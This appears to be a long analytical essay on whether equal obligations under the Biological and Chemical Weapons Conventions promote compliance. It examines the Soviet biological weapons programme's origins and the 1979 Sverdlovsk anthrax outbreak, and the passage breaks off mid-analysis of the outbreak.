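# Violations of the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions, and what they show about fairness and compliance

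## What equal obligations mean and why they are expected to produce compliance

Nearly every state has renounced biological and chemical weapons through the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Each convention bans an entire class of weapon and is nondiscriminatory, meaning that it binds all its parties to the same prohibitions. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, by contrast, lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to every other party. Many people expect states to comply more readily with equal rules, because no party can complain that others keep what it had to give up. The Soviet Union broke the biological convention, however, and Syria and Russia broke the chemical one. These violations count against that expectation, but how much depends on how equal the treaties are, whether governments saw them as fair, and what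 a theory of fair rules predicts.

### The two conventions

Negotiators reached the biological ban first because they stopped trying to get both bans at once. In *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological ... Weapons*, a 2021 note for the United Nations, the legal scholar Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov describes how the link between the two kinds of weapon held up talks until 1971. On 5 August 1971, the United States and a group made up of the Soviet Union and six allies submitted separate but identical drafts. The General Assembly approved the text that December by 110 votes to none, with one abstention, and the convention entered into force on 26 March 1975. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' overview page, *Biological Weapons Convention*, now lists 189 parties and four states that have signed but not ratified.

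Under Article I, each party undertakes "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain microbes or toxins of a kind or in an amount that has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", or weapons and delivery equipment designed for such agents. Other articles require parties to destroy existing stocks or turn them to peaceful ends, and not to help anyone else acquire them. Article I does not mention use, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already outlawed in war. In 1996 Iran sought an amendment to ban biological use explicitly. According to the disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders (2001), in *Challenges to Disarmament Regimes*, Iran wanted the ban after other governments declined to formally condemn Iraq for its gas attacks in the war of 1980–88. Other parties feared that one amendment would invite more,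 so they settled for a declaration that use is effectively a violation of Article I. The Seventh BWC Review Conference (2011) reaffirmed the declaration.

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. *Chemical and Biological Weapons' Disarmament*, by the lawyer Ludovica Poli (2022), counts 193 parties. Article I explicitly bans the use of chemical weapons, along with their development, production, acquisition, stockpiling, retention and transfer, and any military preparations to use them. Parties must also destroy the weapons and weapons factories they have. One paragraph deals with riot control agents, chemicals such as CS tear gas that irritate for a short time. Some delegations wanted to allow these only for the police, while others wanted them for their armed forces too, and there was a worry that a general permission would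 give an unscrupulous state cover for a chemical arsenal. The compromise allows them for law enforcement and bans them as a method of warfare. As Poli notes, the result is bizarre, since a government may use on its own civilians what it may not use on enemy soldiers, but the same rule applies to every party.

Both conventions define weapons by purpose rather than by a fixed list. The chemical convention does list chemicals, but the lists guide inspectors and do not limit the ban. In the text that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention, publishes, toxic chemicals and their precursors are chemical weapons unless someone intends them for a permitted purpose and holds them in types and quantities that fit it. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. It allows chlorine at a waterworks but not in a bomb, and it covers a nerve agent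 first made after 1993 if someone makes it for war. Whether work is lawful therefore depends partly on intentions, which outsiders cannot see. They can rule out a peaceful purpose for tonnes of dried anthrax, but not for a few grams beside a vaccine laboratory.

Zanders points out that each party to the two conventions commits itself individually, so one party's cheating does not release the others. This feature is less obvious but matters more for a government's safety. Under the Geneva Protocol, a state could consider itself free to reply in kind if an enemy used gas first, and several states had said so in formal reservations. The two conventions removed that freedom. A state facing a neighbour with anthrax weapons may build defences, threaten retaliation with other arms, ask for help, or withdraw from the treaty, but it may not keep anthrax weapons of its own. Identical prohibitions can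 therefore burden states very differently. Zanders suggests, plausibly, that Belgium and China would more easily agree on the security benefits of a global ban than Iran and Iraq would.

### Two classes of state under the nuclear treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear weapon states. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the five promise to pursue disarmament in good faith, and all parties have a right to peaceful nuclear technology. In the 2013 essay *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald shows that inspection and monitoring are unequal too. Inspectors may examine all the nuclear facilities of states without nuclear weapons, while inspection of the five is voluntary and covers a tiny fraction of their sites. An international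 agency monitors whether other states are acquiring weapons, but no comparable body monitors whether the five are giving theirs up.

Tannenwald contrasts this with the chemical and biological treaties, where she says all parties accept identical bans and the same verification procedures. She is right about the bans, but only the chemical convention has verification procedures (declarations, inspections and other checks that parties are keeping their promises).

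### Where the equality stops

The conventions impose equal obligations, meaning that every party is under the same prohibitions. They only partly provide equal enforcement, which would mean that every party faces the same consequences for breaking those prohibitions.

A party to the biological convention that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations under Article V. Cuba did so in 1997, convinced that the United States had attacked it with an insect pest. Nobody requested an inspection. The other parties had to judge the charge from what Cuba and the United States submitted, and their report that December reached no definite conclusion. Zanders reads the episode, rather generously, as a sign that the procedure could manage conflict, but it also illustrates the limits of consultation without investigators.

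The other route is Article VI, under which any party may take a complaint to the UN Security Council. The Council may investigate, and parties must cooperate if it does. But any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation, including one into its own conduct. The Soviet Union had a veto, which Russia inherited. Syria has never had one and would need a permanent member to use its veto on Syria's behalf. No party had used Article VI when Poli wrote her chapter. Russia became the first to do so in October 2022, with allegations about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council declined to set up the inquiry Russia wanted.

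The biological convention has no inspectorate to supply facts under Article VI. The whole convention has fifteen articles and, as Tuzmukhamedov remarks, is barely half as long as one article of the chemical convention. In 1986 its parties agreed to exchange information about laboratories and defence programmes, but the agreement is politically rather than legally binding, and participation has been poor. From 1995 to 2001 they negotiated a protocol that would have created an international body to receive declarations, visit sites and investigate suspicious outbreaks of disease. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001 and the negotiations collapsed.

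The chemical convention goes much further. The OPCW receives declarations and inspects declared sites, and any party may demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a place on another party's territory. Under Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the members can suspend a violator's rights and recommend collective measures against it. In cases "of particular gravity" they must bring the matter to the General Assembly and the Security Council, but any permanent member of the Council can veto action there. The courts offer little help in avoiding the veto. In *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties*, the lawyer Treasa Dunworth (2019) notes that a dispute over the convention can go to the International Court of Justice only by mutual consent, which she thinks makes the provision nearly useless. So the chemical convention comes close to equal rules for detecting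 a violation, but the heaviest penalties still depend on who the violator and its allies are.

Developing states have a different complaint, about trade. Article III of the biological convention forbids parties to help anyone make biological weapons, while Article X promises them the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. The same fermenter can be used for either purpose. Since the early 1990s the Australia Group, a club of mostly Western supplier states, has coordinated export controls on biological materials, and its members regard this as carrying out Article III. Many non-aligned states regarded it as a breach of Article X and as discrimination, because a group they did not belong to was deciding which of them could buy what. The members replied that their controls had not held back anyone's development. Zanders thought that whether this was true was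 fast becoming irrelevant, since the controls divided the parties either way.

### Whether governments thought the conventions fair

An equal text does not prove that governments felt fairly treated. The 1971 vote is poor evidence that they did, because it shows only that states consented, and some may have given up little by consenting. President Nixon had halted American production of biological weapons in 1969, which many took as a sign that such weapons had little military use. A government can give up weapons it never wanted without having a view about whether the bargain was just. Near-universal membership is weak evidence for the same reason. Dunworth observes that most parties to treaties of this kind never had the weapons. Taking the nuclear treaty as her example, she adds that states may join to look responsible, to get technical help or to protect their access to trade.

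The best direct evidence is what diplomats said afterwards. In *Notions of Justice in the Biological Weapons Control Regime*, Una Becker-Jakob (2011) studied 75 statements that 17 states made at the convention's review conferences between 1980 and 2006. She searched them for about fifty signal terms, such as "non-discriminatory" and "impartiality", and sorted the justice claims she found by type. She describes the core prohibition as solid and uncontested. The grievances concerned the convention's procedures and benefits. From 1980 onwards, smaller and non-aligned states, including Sweden and Canada, objected that taking complaints to the Security Council gave permanent members and their allies a better chance than others of having their complaints acted on. Non-aligned states also objected to the export controls. After 2001, many resented the annual meetings that replaced the failed protocol,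 because the Bush administration had in effect chosen the agenda and other governments could only accept or reject it.

Governments did not attack the biological ban in the way they attacked the nuclear one, plausibly because its prohibitions apply equally to all states. But the absence of complaint does not show that they believed the rule deserved obedience. Becker-Jakob says that her method cannot always distinguish a conviction from an interest presented as one. She found no claims of justice in the statements of the larger Western states or of the Eastern European group, which included the Soviet Union and later Russia. Her sample did not include Syria, and her study does not cover the chemical convention. There is therefore almost no evidence about whether the three violators regarded the rules as fair.

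Her material does show what governments did when they felt unfairly treated. In 2006 Western states wanted an action plan to improve how parties implemented the convention in national law, as Article IV already required. The non-aligned states would accept it only alongside a second plan on sharing technology, and the first plan failed. The non-aligned states were withholding cooperation on strengthening the treaty, which is far less serious than building weapons.

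### From fairness to compliance

The fullest account of why fairness should matter comes from the international lawyer Thomas Franck. In *Legitimacy in the International System* (1988), he called it surprising that nations ever obey international law, given how little coercion backs it. He argued that they obey because they see its rules as legitimate, meaning that they believe the rules ought to be obeyed because of how they were made or what they require, apart from any reward or punishment. In *Fairness in International Law and Institutions* (1995), he begins the argument with research on ordinary Americans, who obeyed the law out of a sense of obligation whether or not they risked punishment. He thinks states are similar in this respect.

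For Franck, fairness has two independent parts. One is distributive justice, the question of who gets what. The other is legitimacy, which he ties to "right process" in making and applying a rule. Four properties raise a rule's legitimacy:

- determinacy, or how clearly its text tells states what to do;
- symbolic validation, the ceremony and pedigree that mark it as authoritative;
- coherence, which includes treating like cases alike;
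- adherence, or whether its makers followed the community's accepted rules for making rules.

The more of these a rule has, the more strongly it promotes compliance.

Little of this is about equality as such. Right process among states rests on sovereign equality and consent, and the parties to the nuclear treaty also consented to it, so it does about as well as the two conventions on that criterion. The conventions do better on coherence and distributive justice, because neither divides its parties into those that may keep the weapon and those that may not. They are mixed on determinacy, since "never in any circumstances" is plain but "protective purposes" leaves room for argument. Franck thinks states use such room. He writes that few states "wish to be perceived as acting in obvious violation" of a recognised rule, so a state that finds a rule inconvenient will look for a permissive reading,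 which is easier to find in a vague text.

Tannenwald argues that fairness matters by examining an unequal treaty, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. She defines justice as an equitable distribution of benefits and burdens, and fairness as a lack of bias, with like cases treated alike. She thinks states can accept unequal rules if the inequality has a principled basis, which for this treaty was the promise that the five recognised nuclear powers would eventually disarm. She argues that the treaty loses legitimacy as that promise becomes less credible. Sceptics reply that governments decide whether to seek nuclear weapons on security grounds, that India, Iran and North Korea would have sought them however well the five had behaved, and that complaints of injustice are an excuse. Tannenwald answers that many states make the same complaints without seeking nuclear weapons.

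That is a good answer to the charge of cynicism, but if states can resent a treaty for decades and still keep it, resentment is not enough to make them break it. The harm Tannenwald documents is mostly that states without the bomb resist stricter inspections and tighter rules on withdrawal, and that the nuclear powers cannot get them to care more about Iran's and North Korea's conduct. Becker-Jakob found much the same in the biological convention. The popular belief that states obey equal rules better therefore goes beyond what Tannenwald shows and relies heavily on Franck's general claim that legitimacy strengthens compliance.

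### What the cases should look like if the expectation is right

The simplest prediction is that parties will violate equal treaties less often than unequal ones. Counting violations is not enough to test this, because the biological convention has no inspectors and its known violations are therefore a minimum. Zanders also argues that governments will not give up a weapon if doing so makes them less secure, and that they readily accept a ban when they agree the weapon is of little use. Equal treaties may therefore exist mainly where compliance was going to be easy, and a good record under them could owe more to the weapon's limited usefulness than to the fairness of the rule. The comparison with the nuclear treaty's violators has to allow for this.

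Franck's theory allows for some cheating. If legitimacy is only one influence on a government's decision, the government may still break a rule it respects when its security stakes are high enough, meaning what it believes it would gain or lose in military safety, or in its own survival in power, by obeying. So violations should cluster where the stakes are high. Testing this requires evidence of the stakes other than the violation itself, since otherwise every breach could be taken as proof that the stakes were high. A violation for a small gain, such as the use of a banned poison where a bullet would have worked, would count against the theory.

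The remaining prediction is that a government that accepts a rule as legitimate, or knows that others do, will hide a breach, deny it or claim that the rule permits it, rather than openly defend it. Differences in how governments talk about biological and chemical weapons give this some support. Zanders, in *NPT Article VI and BTWC Article IX*, points out that no state claims to have biological weapons, and that Bashar al-Assad, in a January 2009 interview, more or less admitted to having chemical weapons while flatly denying biological ones. Syria had not yet joined the chemical convention.

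However, a government that feels no shame about a weapon may still hide it because it fears sanctions or because secrecy makes the weapon more useful. Denial is stronger evidence of shame when exposure would do the violator little harm, for instance because it holds a veto. A party to either convention may lawfully withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it has to give notice and state its reasons. A government that stays in and cheats has decided that it is better off appearing to comply.

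## Why the Soviet Union built a biological weapons programme after signing the ban

The Soviet Union approved a large new biological weapons programme a few months before it signed the ban, and built most of it afterwards. The arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg (2014) testified to a committee of the US Congress, in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, that the Communist Party's Central Committee gave its approval at the very end of 1971. Soviet diplomats had submitted their draft of the convention in August 1971, and the government signed the finished text in April 1972. When it ratified the convention in 1975, it announced that it possessed no biological weapons, although it had been working on them since 1928. The work became illegal when the convention came into force in March 1975.

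Russia has never opened the files on this decision. Most of what outsiders know comes from Leitenberg and the microbiologist Raymond Zilinskas, who published a long history of the programme in 2012. They interviewed about a dozen of its former scientists and dozens of other people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' review, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Zilinskas later tried to reconstruct the decision in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016). He admits that the scientists' clearances were too low for them to have witnessed it, so he inferred parts of his account from how the Soviet government usually worked.

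### A stalled programme

In the late 1960s the programme was small compared with the nuclear, chemical and missile programmes. Igor Domaradskij, a microbiologist who later headed a research council within it, recalled that it had become so unproductive that the military command considered ending it. Zilinskas gives two reasons why it was doing badly. Most top defence ministry officials had come to think that nuclear weapons made biological ones superfluous, and Soviet biology was weak. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko had persuaded Stalin, and then Khrushchev, to suppress genetics in favour of his own theories. Although the government dropped him after 1964, his followers kept many senior posts. In the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists did not understand molecular biology.

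One piece of evidence, however, suggests that the Soviet leadership was already worried about American biological weapons. Raymond Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst whom Zilinskas quotes, found an index entry in a Moscow archive for a secret decree of August 1967. The decree reviewed what looked like an extensive American programme of chemical and biological warfare and called for matching Soviet preparations. Oddly, Zilinskas cites it in support of his picture of decline. Garthoff could not obtain the decree itself.

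### From memorandum to decree

The push for a new programme came from Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist in his mid-thirties. He had joined the Communist Party at 28. In 1970 the Soviet Academy of Sciences made him a full member, and soon afterwards he became one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the small committee that ruled the country. He also advised the Military-Industrial Commission, which supervised weapons development.

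In 1970 or early 1971 Ovchinnikov wrote to the Central Committee, arguing that the Soviet Union had to apply modern biotechnology to biological weapons. Nobody outside Russia has produced the memorandum. The account comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, a defector who had directed one of the programme's institutes. He had not read the memorandum, but friends in the Academy had told him the gist. Ovchinnikov reportedly modelled it on a physicist's 1938 letter urging Stalin to acquire nuclear weapons. He said that the new methods were vital to national defence and, like the nuclear programme, would need a long commitment and a great deal of state money. In slides for CISSM (2013), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, Leitenberg names three other scientists as co-authors.

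Ovchinnikov was promoting what genetic engineering might do in the future. The technique, which moves genes from one organism into another, barely existed at the time, and the first experiments that joined DNA from different sources were published only in 1972.

He needed a military ally and found one in Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov, a physician who had run the Red Army's medical service during the Second World War. Since the 1950s Smirnov had headed the biological warfare directorate of the General Staff, the military's central planning body. Domaradskij called him "our apologist for biological warfare". By the late 1960s Smirnov was defending his programme against officials in his own ministry who said it was not solving any problems. Ovchinnikov's proposal let him answer that the new biology might produce better weapons and that the Americans might develop them first.

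Zilinskas thinks the General Staff then made the real decision. His evidence is interviews that American researchers held with former Soviet planners in the early 1990s. Colonel-General Andrian Danilevich, a senior strategist, told them that Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, took little interest in military affairs and trembled when an exercise required him to decide on using nuclear weapons. Brezhnev had, in Danilevich's words, "ceded control over military decisions to the Minister of Defense". Another analyst said that the Politburo did not seriously challenge what the military wanted. The interviews are good evidence about Soviet weapons decisions in general but weaker evidence about this one, because the word "biological" does not occur in either of the two volumes.

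*Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) gives Brezhnev a larger part. Ken Alibek, who became the second most senior official on the programme's civilian side before he defected, describes practical-minded generals who wanted explosive weapons and had little interest in germs. He says Ovchinnikov won the argument by giving Brezhnev and his aides private lectures on genetics. Alibek was a student until 1975 and must have heard this from colleagues. But the American geneticist Joshua Lederberg noted in 1985 that Ovchinnikov had told him of Brezhnev's personal backing for modernising Soviet biology, though Ovchinnikov mentioned only medicine and agriculture. The two accounts of Brezhnev's role can both be true. Once officials learned that Brezhnev favoured something, they said that "there is an opinion" and carried it out without asking questions, so his approval may have mattered even if he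 left every detail to the soldiers.

Sources disagree about the date of the decree that created Biopreparat. Zilinskas describes a top secret edict of 1971 that gave military biotechnology high priority and ordered the creation of Biopreparat, an organisation that would pass as civilian. Alibek dates both the decree and the founding of Biopreparat to 1973. In the same year, the Central Committee approved a new Fifteenth Directorate of the military to replace Smirnov's old directorate and run the expanded programme, with Smirnov still in charge. The leadership probably agreed in principle in 1971 and issued the implementing orders over the next two years. A further edict in 1974, which was not secret, promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry.

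### Biopreparat and the rest of the programme

Biopreparat was officially a state pharmaceutical agency, but it answered to the Fifteenth Directorate. It did some real civilian work, which helped hide its purpose. The defence ministry kept its own older institutes, and the ministries of agriculture and health ran others. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities across these four bodies, besides a military test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Several institutes of the Academy of Sciences also contributed research.

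At least seven or eight of the facilities were standby plants, meant to produce weapons only if the government expected a major war and ordered them to start. Within a year, they could have been making thousands of tonnes of biological agents. This capacity makes it hard to believe Russia's current claim that the programme was purely defensive, because testing vaccines does not require such large quantities.

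Alibek and Handelman put the programme's workforce at more than 60,000 in the late 1980s, about half of them in Biopreparat. This figure relies on Alibek's word, and Leitenberg has warned audiences that only some of what Alibek says is right. But it is consistent with other accounts of tens of thousands of workers.

The programme hid its purpose from most of these people as well as from foreigners. The CISSM slides describe layers of cover stories. Local residents were told that an institute did civilian research, and much of the staff were told that it worked on defences against biological attack. Only people with a special clearance officially knew that the aim was to make weapons, and at one virus institute just 30 of the 4,200 employees held it. Domaradskij scoffed that one would have to be very young not to understand what the work was for.

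### The military balance

The General Staff had real enemies in the United States and China. Around 1970 it believed that it was behind the United States in missile quality, multiple warheads and the command of its nuclear forces. Zilinskas reasons that Soviet planners expected to emerge from an all-out nuclear war worse off than the Americans, and could have seen a weapon that spread disease among American survivors as a way to narrow the gap. He also points to China, whose troops fought Soviet troops on the border in 1969. Danilevich recalled that the General Staff held three exercises in the Far East for every one in the West. Many of the former weapons scientists took China to be the target because it had so many more people.

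The evidence for these fears does not depend on the weapons programme, as a fair test of the security explanation requires. But the fears are hard to connect to the weapons that the programme produced. Leitenberg found that its delivery systems relied on medium-range bombers and could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska. Alibek describes a 1988 meeting about loading disease agents onto the SS-18 missile, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas concluded that the military never finished such a warhead. They also found no weapon for use on the battlefield.

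That leaves Europe and China as possible targets, but the evidence is inconsistent. In *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the historian Alex Wellerstein's (2012) notes from a talk, Leitenberg apparently ruled out China. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that Europe and China must have been the targets, since nothing else was in range. In *Book Review*, an assessment of the 2012 history, Carus (2014) observes that almost nothing is known about how the Soviet military meant to use the weapons. He finds it hard to believe that so large an effort yielded so little military capability. Something may be missing from the record, as he suspects, but the programme could also have grown this large for other reasons, without a clear military plan.

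Secrecy further reduced what the weapons could do for Soviet security. It gave the Soviet Union the chance of surprising an enemy in wartime, but a country cannot deter anyone with a weapon it hides, so the weapons offered no protection in peacetime.

Many in the defence ministry thought nuclear weapons were enough, even though they were responsible for the country's defence and knew about the American missiles and the Chinese border. A chemist and a military doctor had to talk the generals into the programme, which would have been unnecessary if the need had been obvious. These doubts are the main problem for the simple explanation that the security stakes were so high that they overrode the treaty. According to the CISSM slides, the ministry was "not enthused" even after the decision and partly carried on with its older methods. Zilinskas writes at one point that there was probably no opposition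 within the General Staff to acquiring new weapons through biotechnology, which is difficult to reconcile with his own account of Smirnov's struggles unless Smirnov had won the argument by then.

A weaker security motive fits the evidence better. Danilevich said that chemical weapons were of secondary importance, but that Moscow was unwilling to let the Americans get ahead and so built an equivalent of whatever they had. The Soviet military copied American technology almost as a matter of policy. On this view, believing that the United States was developing biological weapons was enough reason for the military to develop its own, even without a plan for them.

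### Nixon's renunciation and Soviet disbelief

The United States appeared to have removed that reason. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and confined American research to defence. Over the next three years the army destroyed its stocks in front of reporters, and about 2,200 researchers and technicians lost their jobs. Nixon gave most of the buildings at Fort Detrick in Maryland, the centre of the old programme, to the National Cancer Institute.

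"We didn't believe a word of Nixon's announcement," Alibek and Handelman write. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured Fort Detrick and complained that the visit was superficial. The conversion had hardly begun, and he saw the building much as the army had left it. Soviet officials also suspected that the American government had closed its own laboratories and moved the work to private firms and universities. This was not absurd, since before 1969 the American programme had placed 440 contracts with private firms and 288 with universities and colleges. Wellerstein adds the simplest explanation, that Soviet officials expected the Americans to cheat because they would have done so themselves.

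Every former scientist whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended briefings at which the KGB, the security service, said that the Americans were making biological weapons and that the Soviet Union must do the same. Some found the briefings crude. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of the intelligence services, who saw the raw reports, must have known that the American programme was over. They may not have told anyone. Military intelligence habitually exaggerated American strength to the General Staff, which passed the exaggerations to the Politburo and got its funds. A planner in the middle of this chain could have sincerely believed that the American programme continued because people above and beside him, who knew better, had misled him or kept quiet.

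Alibek's view changed after he toured American sites in 1991 and found no weapons work. He came to think that the most senior officials had always known the truth and had kept up the story to give their staff a sense of urgency. That is a guess, but it has some support. According to Leitenberg, Soviet intelligence never located a single site of the supposed American programme in more than twenty years. Honest suspicion could explain the decision of 1971, but it is a much less convincing reason for continuing into the 1980s.

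### The American deception

The United States had encouraged the suspicion. From about 1965, the FBI and the US Army used double agents, including the Soviet military intelligence officer Dmitri Polyakov, to mislead Moscow about American chemical and biological research. At first, the biological part of the operation was meant to mislead Soviet analysts about which biological agents the Americans had chosen. After Nixon's announcement, the messages claimed that the United States was secretly keeping an offensive programme. The CIA and the National Security Council learned of this only in 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year, though it is not clear how. Wellerstein points out that a government can hardly expect to be believed if it tells a rival that part of the rival's intelligence was invented.

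Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, raised the possibility that the deception had backfired. Leitenberg and Zilinskas took this seriously in their history, writing that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax (quoted in *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, Bangor Daily News, 2012). The FAS review draws a milder point from the same book, that the deception may have reinforced a belief the Soviet side already held, one that "lent impetus, if not legitimacy" to the programme.

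By 2014, however, Leitenberg had concluded that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the convention. He told Congress that he based this on interviews with former Politburo staff, Foreign Ministry officials and senior scientists from the programme. In his CISSM slides the year before, he had given his reasons: no informant had ever heard of the American messages, and the messages do not appear in any account of the 1971 memorandum or in the available Politburo papers.

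This is weaker evidence than it might seem. The papers date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision, and had no particular reason to mention a spy's reports from 1970. Soviet secrecy would in any case have kept the source of such reports from scientists and diplomats. Their most likely readers were a few officers in intelligence and the General Staff, and nobody has interviewed them about the reports. Still, Leitenberg's main point is plausible. The Soviet programme was four decades old, and the 1967 decree suggests that its leaders were already reacting to American weapons before Nixon gave them up. The deception may have confirmed their suspicions but probably did not create them. It could also have led to more work on anthrax without causing the decision to cheat, so the book's suggestion and Leitenberg's later conclusion do not strictly conflict.

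### Scientists and their budgets

Ovchinnikov's motives are better attested than anyone else's. Several scientists who knew the programme told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that he had no personal interest in biological weapons. He wanted influence, and he wanted money for molecular biology, which Soviet science badly needed after Lysenko. He reportedly complained that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas allows that the quotation may be apocryphal. Carus accepts the general picture that enterprising biologists used the military's interest to revive their field, and the CISSM slides call the motive behind the memorandum parochial.

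The edict of 1974, issued three years after the secret one, fits this account because it gave civilian biology the support that Ovchinnikov had wanted. The witnesses are mostly scientists, who saw the academic side of the story and not the military side, and it suits them to remember the weapons as a pretext for good research. But several of them gave the same account, and nothing in the other evidence contradicts it.

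A scientist's need for funds explains why somebody proposed the programme, but not why the state agreed to pay for it. Part of the answer may lie in the military bureaucracy. Smirnov had a directorate to protect. The Military-Industrial Commission took on the new programme and, Leitenberg and Zilinskas judge, became crucial to its survival. Very few people knew enough to object, and no parliament or outside body reviewed the spending. Leitenberg raises the possibility that this was a weapons programme "run amok", with enormous research and production and hardly any idea of how to use the results. Wellerstein would like to believe this but doubts it is the whole explanation. This explanation is more persuasive for the later years than for 1971. Bureaucracies are good at continuing what they have started, but in 1971 the existing bureaucracy was weak and the programme was in danger of closing.

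### The small risk of getting caught

Britain's original proposal for a biological treaty included a ban on research and provisions for on-site inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both when they negotiated the final text. Soviet officials considering cheating in 1971 could therefore expect that no inspector would ever have the right to visit. Zilinskas counts the good prospects for secrecy among the factors behind the decision. Western governments had suspicions, especially after an outbreak of anthrax at Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they had no detailed inside account until Pasechnik defected in 1989.

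The opportunity may have looked better because the Americans had stopped. The CISSM slides suggest that the Soviet government saw a chance to gain an advantage that no rival would share. They cite Arkady Shevchenko, a senior Soviet diplomat who defected, on the attitude of the foreign minister and the defence ministry, and summarise it as "pure cynical deception". This explanation is hard to reconcile with the belief that Washington was cheating too, since a government cannot expect to be the only one with a weapon if it thinks its enemy also has it. But officials may have disagreed about whether the Americans had stopped, in which case the programme could have won support both from those who feared an American programme and from those who knew it had ended.

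Signing the convention was also useful to Brezhnev, who was seeking better relations with the West. Moscow signed it a month before concluding the first major agreement limiting nuclear missiles. He reportedly assured the Politburo in 1971 that communists would "have to string along with the capitalists for a while" for the sake of credits and technology, while the military programmes went on. The source is second-hand, but if he said this, it would explain how the same leadership could approve the treaty and the weapons within months of each other. Alternatively, hardly anyone may have connected the two decisions, and the diplomats who negotiated the convention may have known nothing about the plans for Biopreparat.

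Still, a low risk of detection cannot explain why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons. The United States signed the same unverified treaty and could have cheated with at least as good a chance of success, but it destroyed its stocks. Because the treaty had no inspections, doubters could find very little in it to use against Ovchinnikov and Smirnov when they argued for the programme.

### Whether anyone considered the treaty's fairness

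None of these accounts shows a Soviet official asking whether the convention was fair. Zilinskas lists six factors behind the decision: the older programme, a civilian industry that could serve as cover, the scientists' lobbying, the military's desire for Western technology, the balance of forces, and the prospect of secrecy. The convention figures in the last, as something to evade. It seems to have affected how the Soviet Union made the weapons far more than whether it made them. Because the work was about to become illegal, the government classified it more strictly than it did nuclear weapons.

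The existing accounts record an argument within the defence ministry over whether the weapons were useful, but none over whether it was right to break the treaty. Someone may still have raised that question, and a memorandum objecting that the Soviet Union was about to sign a fair bargain and break it could be in an archive. Russia keeps all the documents from the time classified, and the officers and officials who ran the military side have spoken of the programme only to deny that it existed or that it was offensive.

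The people who ran the programme took some care over what its workers knew about the ban. When the convention came into force, *Pravda*, the party newspaper, reported it without printing the articles that prohibit the weapons and require their destruction. Scientists in Biopreparat say that nobody told them about the convention, though they have a motive to say so. According to the CISSM slides, staff at the defence ministry's own institutes were told about it, but also that the United States was breaking it and that their job was to defend the motherland. The claim about the United States is the closest the record comes to an argument about fairness, since it implies that nobody has to obey a rule that the other side ignores. As far as anyone can tell, officials used it to reassure the staff after the leadership had already decided to go ahead.

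## How the Soviet violation was suspected, denied, admitted and left unresolved

An outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in April and May 1979, four years after the biological convention came into force. Reports reached the Western press early the next year. Soviet medical and veterinary journals then reported that anthrax had broken out among livestock south of the city and that people had caught it by eating the meat or handling the animals. American officials believed that spores had escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the city. They said the facility was mass-producing the bacterium, according to The Moscow Times' 1994 news report *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*.

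### The tainted-meat story

Part of the Soviet explanation was true, which made it hard to disprove. Anthrax had been present in the region's animals since before the 1917 revolution, and sheep and cattle did die of it that April. The authorities also acted on the explanation. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes how posters and newspapers warned residents about uninspected meat, while officials at highway checkpoints burned any that came in from the south. But fire brigades in the worst-hit district also washed trees and the outsides of buildings, which contaminated meat would not seem to require, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records.

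Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, spent years asking Moscow to let in independent scientists. In 1988, nine years after the accident, two Soviet physicians who had worked on the outbreak came to the United States and presented figures in support of the cover story: 79 intestinal cases with 64 deaths, and 17 skin cases with none. Meselson and three of his later co-authors questioned them and thought the account was plausible but needed more evidence.

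Meselson's team finally reached Sverdlovsk in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. They had to reconstruct the outbreak without the hospital records. They used a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled from KGB files to compensate the families. They also read names and dates off gravestones, and interviewed survivors and the relatives and friends of the dead. They identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died.

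Russian pathologists had kept notes on 42 of the autopsies, and these showed that the victims had inhaled anthrax. *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak of 1979* (Abramova, Grinberg and colleagues, 1993) reports the same damage throughout the series. The lymph nodes that drain the lungs had bled and contained dead tissue, as happens when anthrax is inhaled.

To find out where the victims had breathed in the anthrax, Meselson's team mapped where 66 patients, some of them survivors, had probably spent the daytime in the first week of April. The team knew both the home and the workplace of each. Fifty-seven of the daytime locations were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city, and three more patients lived in the strip. Five men who neither lived nor worked in the area had attended reserve training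 at an army base next to Compound 19, in classes that began on Monday 2 April.

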